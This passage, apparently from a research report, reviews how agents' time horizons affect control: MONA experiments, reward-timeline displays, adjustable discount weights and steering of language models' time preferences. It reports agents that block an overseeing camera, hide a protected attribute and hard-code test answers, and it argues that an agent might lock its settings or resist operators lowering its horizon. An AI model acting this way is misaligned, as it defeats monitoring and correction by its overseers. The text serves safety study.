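A third experiment varied the horizon. An agent on a grid with two boxes earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then get both boxes into the hole and earn 2. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good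 performance without the agent blocking the camera.

This is the most direct evidence that a longer horizon can make an agent harder to control. But the task is tiny, and the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved well. An overseer of a hard task wouldn't have such a policy.

The intermediate horizons in this experiment were sharp cutoffs. The agent gave full weight to rewards in the next few steps, added the overseer's approval, and ignored everything later. A discount factor reduces the weight on later rewards gradually, so a large enough reward can still make a cheat that takes many steps worthwhile.

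The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality again, because the copy picked up the summary's tone and made more profitable decisions. Approval based on actual results restores the incentive that the short horizon had removed.

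### Long tasks and quick harms

Short horizons can prevent agents from doing the long tasks people want them to do. On AppWorld, as the previous section described, a discount of 0.95 per turn halved one model's success on hard tasks. MONA can keep long tasks possible by supplying the missing foresight, but only when the overseer can recognise a good step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a mistake. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use the method for the systems of the time and to improve monitoring first.

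A short horizon also doesn't prevent harm within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that simply returned the expected answer to each test. MONA can't remove that incentive because the cheat earns its reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. For a very capable agent, a safe step might be too small to be practical.

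A shortsighted agent has less reason to make a dangerous long-term plan, but also less reason to avoid damage that appears later. In the hazard fork at γ = 0.4, for example, the agent takes a gain that an equal loss then cancels. An overseer can penalise delayed damage only if they foresee it.

MONA doesn't fully settle an agent's goal horizon either. Its overseer rewards steps that look good for the long term, so an agent could learn to care about the long term. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which a company rewards an agent immediately for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges these actions well, aiming for long-term profit may be the best way to earn the reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating but can't guarantee that the agent won't do it for other reasons. Their experiments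 measured behaviour in the training tasks, so they don't show how far ahead the agents' goals reached.

### Seeing when an agent expects its reward

A designer could also keep the horizon long and show when the agent expects its rewards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) starts with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. At γ = 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down 3.52. A timeline of the expected rewards shows why the drone would choose to fly down, which isn't clear from the two values alone.

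| Delay in steps | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3.26 | 0.81 |

Temporal reward decomposition trains a network to predict a timeline of expected rewards, with one output for each delay and a final output for everything later. The training target for delay i is γ times the next state's prediction for delay i − 1. The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, so the agent can still choose actions as usual. An overseer could also reconstruct a timeline from values at several discount factors, but that inversion magnifies small errors. Predicting each delay directly avoids this problem but requires more outputs. The method can cover a longer period by grouping several steps into one output.

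Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way, and the new agents played about as well as the originals. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, with less certainty about the timing of later ones. In Breakout, the prediction for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the remaining bricks. The researchers didn't test whether these displays help people predict or correct an agent.

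A timeline would reveal some problems better than others. In the camera task, an overseer who knew that each episode should earn one reward could notice that the agent expected two. In the loan task, an agent that leaks nationality expects the same kind of reward as an honest agent, at the same time, so its timeline would at most show more confidence. If a language-model agent earns a single reward at the end of a task, its timeline would show little more than the chance of success and the expected finishing time.

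### Weights that people can adjust

An agent that combines several value estimates could also let people change its horizon after training. In the jackpot fork, the agent with heads at γ = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 waits for the delayed 200 if it weights their values equally. An operator who wanted quicker results could lower the weight on γ = 0.9 without retraining the agent.

Such a control may be hard to use. If the other two heads share the remaining weight equally, the agent keeps choosing to wait until the weight on γ = 0.9 falls below about 6%, then switches abruptly. If the heads learned the value of the agent's old behaviour, their estimates may also be wrong once new weights change that behaviour. These problems follow from how the agents work, but none of the experiments in earlier sections had people adjust the weights of a trained agent.

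Learned weights are harder still to oversee, because they can drift during training and differ from state to state. Sun's router, for example, learned to shift between heads in ways that improved its training objective but not its landings. An operator can freeze the weights after training, but this won't fix bad weights.

An agent's horizon can change even when the rule for setting its weights is fixed. To stick to its original plan, the agent has to shift weight towards larger discount factors as time passes, so an operator who approved the starting mixture could soon be supervising a much more farsighted agent.

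Keeping the weights constant avoids this but causes preference reversals, as with the agent that planned to wait for a reward of 15 and then took the earlier 10. Ten steps ahead, that agent valued the 15 at 2.12 more than the 10. If it had foreseen its change of mind, it would have given up to 2.12 in immediate reward for a way to make itself wait. It might remove the option of taking the 10, lock its settings, or start a process it can't cancel. Any of these could also stop people from correcting it later.

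This doesn't require sophisticated reasoning. In the agent built by Samiei and colleagues, each table estimates the value of what the agent will actually do, including its changes of mind. If that agent could try a lock during training, it could learn from experience that using the lock is beneficial. Heads trained by Q-learning would probably miss the benefit, because each one is trained as if the agent will later choose the actions that head rates highest. This is a prediction, since the agents in earlier sections had no such lock to try.

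An agent with a single discount factor has no reason to restrict its future choices to guard against its own preference reversals, but it can still have a reason to resist other people. Ten steps ahead, an agent with γ = 0.99 values the reward of 15 at 13.30 and the reward of 10 at 9.04. If it expects its operators to lower γ to 0.5, which would make it take the 10, it has a reason to give up as much as about 4.25 in discounted reward to prevent the change. An adjustable horizon therefore makes the agent easier to control only if the agent can't, or doesn't, plan around the adjustment.

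### Measuring and steering language models

Researchers can test language models' preferences and alter their internal activity, although these models don't have separate value heads to reweight. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire about choosing between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. They fitted hyperbolic curves to the answers and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of people. Money 100 days away keeps 43% of its value at the human rate of about 0.013 per day, and 71% at a rate of 0.004.

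Models that appeared patient in a questionnaire did not necessarily use a time limit sensibly. In another test, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt gave a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model still picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and some of the smaller models in that group relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

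In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) tried to change such preferences directly in the larger Qwen3-32B. They recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of short-term and long-term answers, then subtracted the average for one group from the average for the other. This gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the model's activity while it answered.

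They then asked the model whether to take some money now or more money later, a kind of question they hadn't used to find the direction. The table shows how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model preferred it, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years.

| Steering | Later sum needed | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly short-term | 8.34 times | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 times | 54.7% |
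| Strongly long-term | 1.12 times | 80.4% |

At a delay of ten years, the two extremes differed by a factor of more than 56. The real difference may be larger, because the model steered towards the short term chose the immediate sum over even the largest delayed offer, which was 100 times as much. Random directions of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also steered the smaller model toward both short-term and long-term answers, raising the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. Steering worked best several layers before the layer where they could detect the preference most accurately, and stronger steering made the model's writing worse. Detecting an agent's time preference accurately therefore doesn't guarantee a good way to change it.

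The effect on planning was smaller. On a benchmark of travel itineraries, Mráz and Shenk found that moderate long-term steering increased the share of common-sense checks the model passed, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering reduced it. They caution that the direction may also represent abstraction or urgency, since long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent. They also didn't compare steering with asking the model to think further ahead.

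Both experiments measure what a model chooses or writes in response to a prompt. Mráz and Shenk note that a model might pursue goals over a different horizon from the one it presents to users, which would be hard to detect from its answers. For example, a model's advice to take money now or wait ten years for more may not show whether the model has a ten-year goal of its own.
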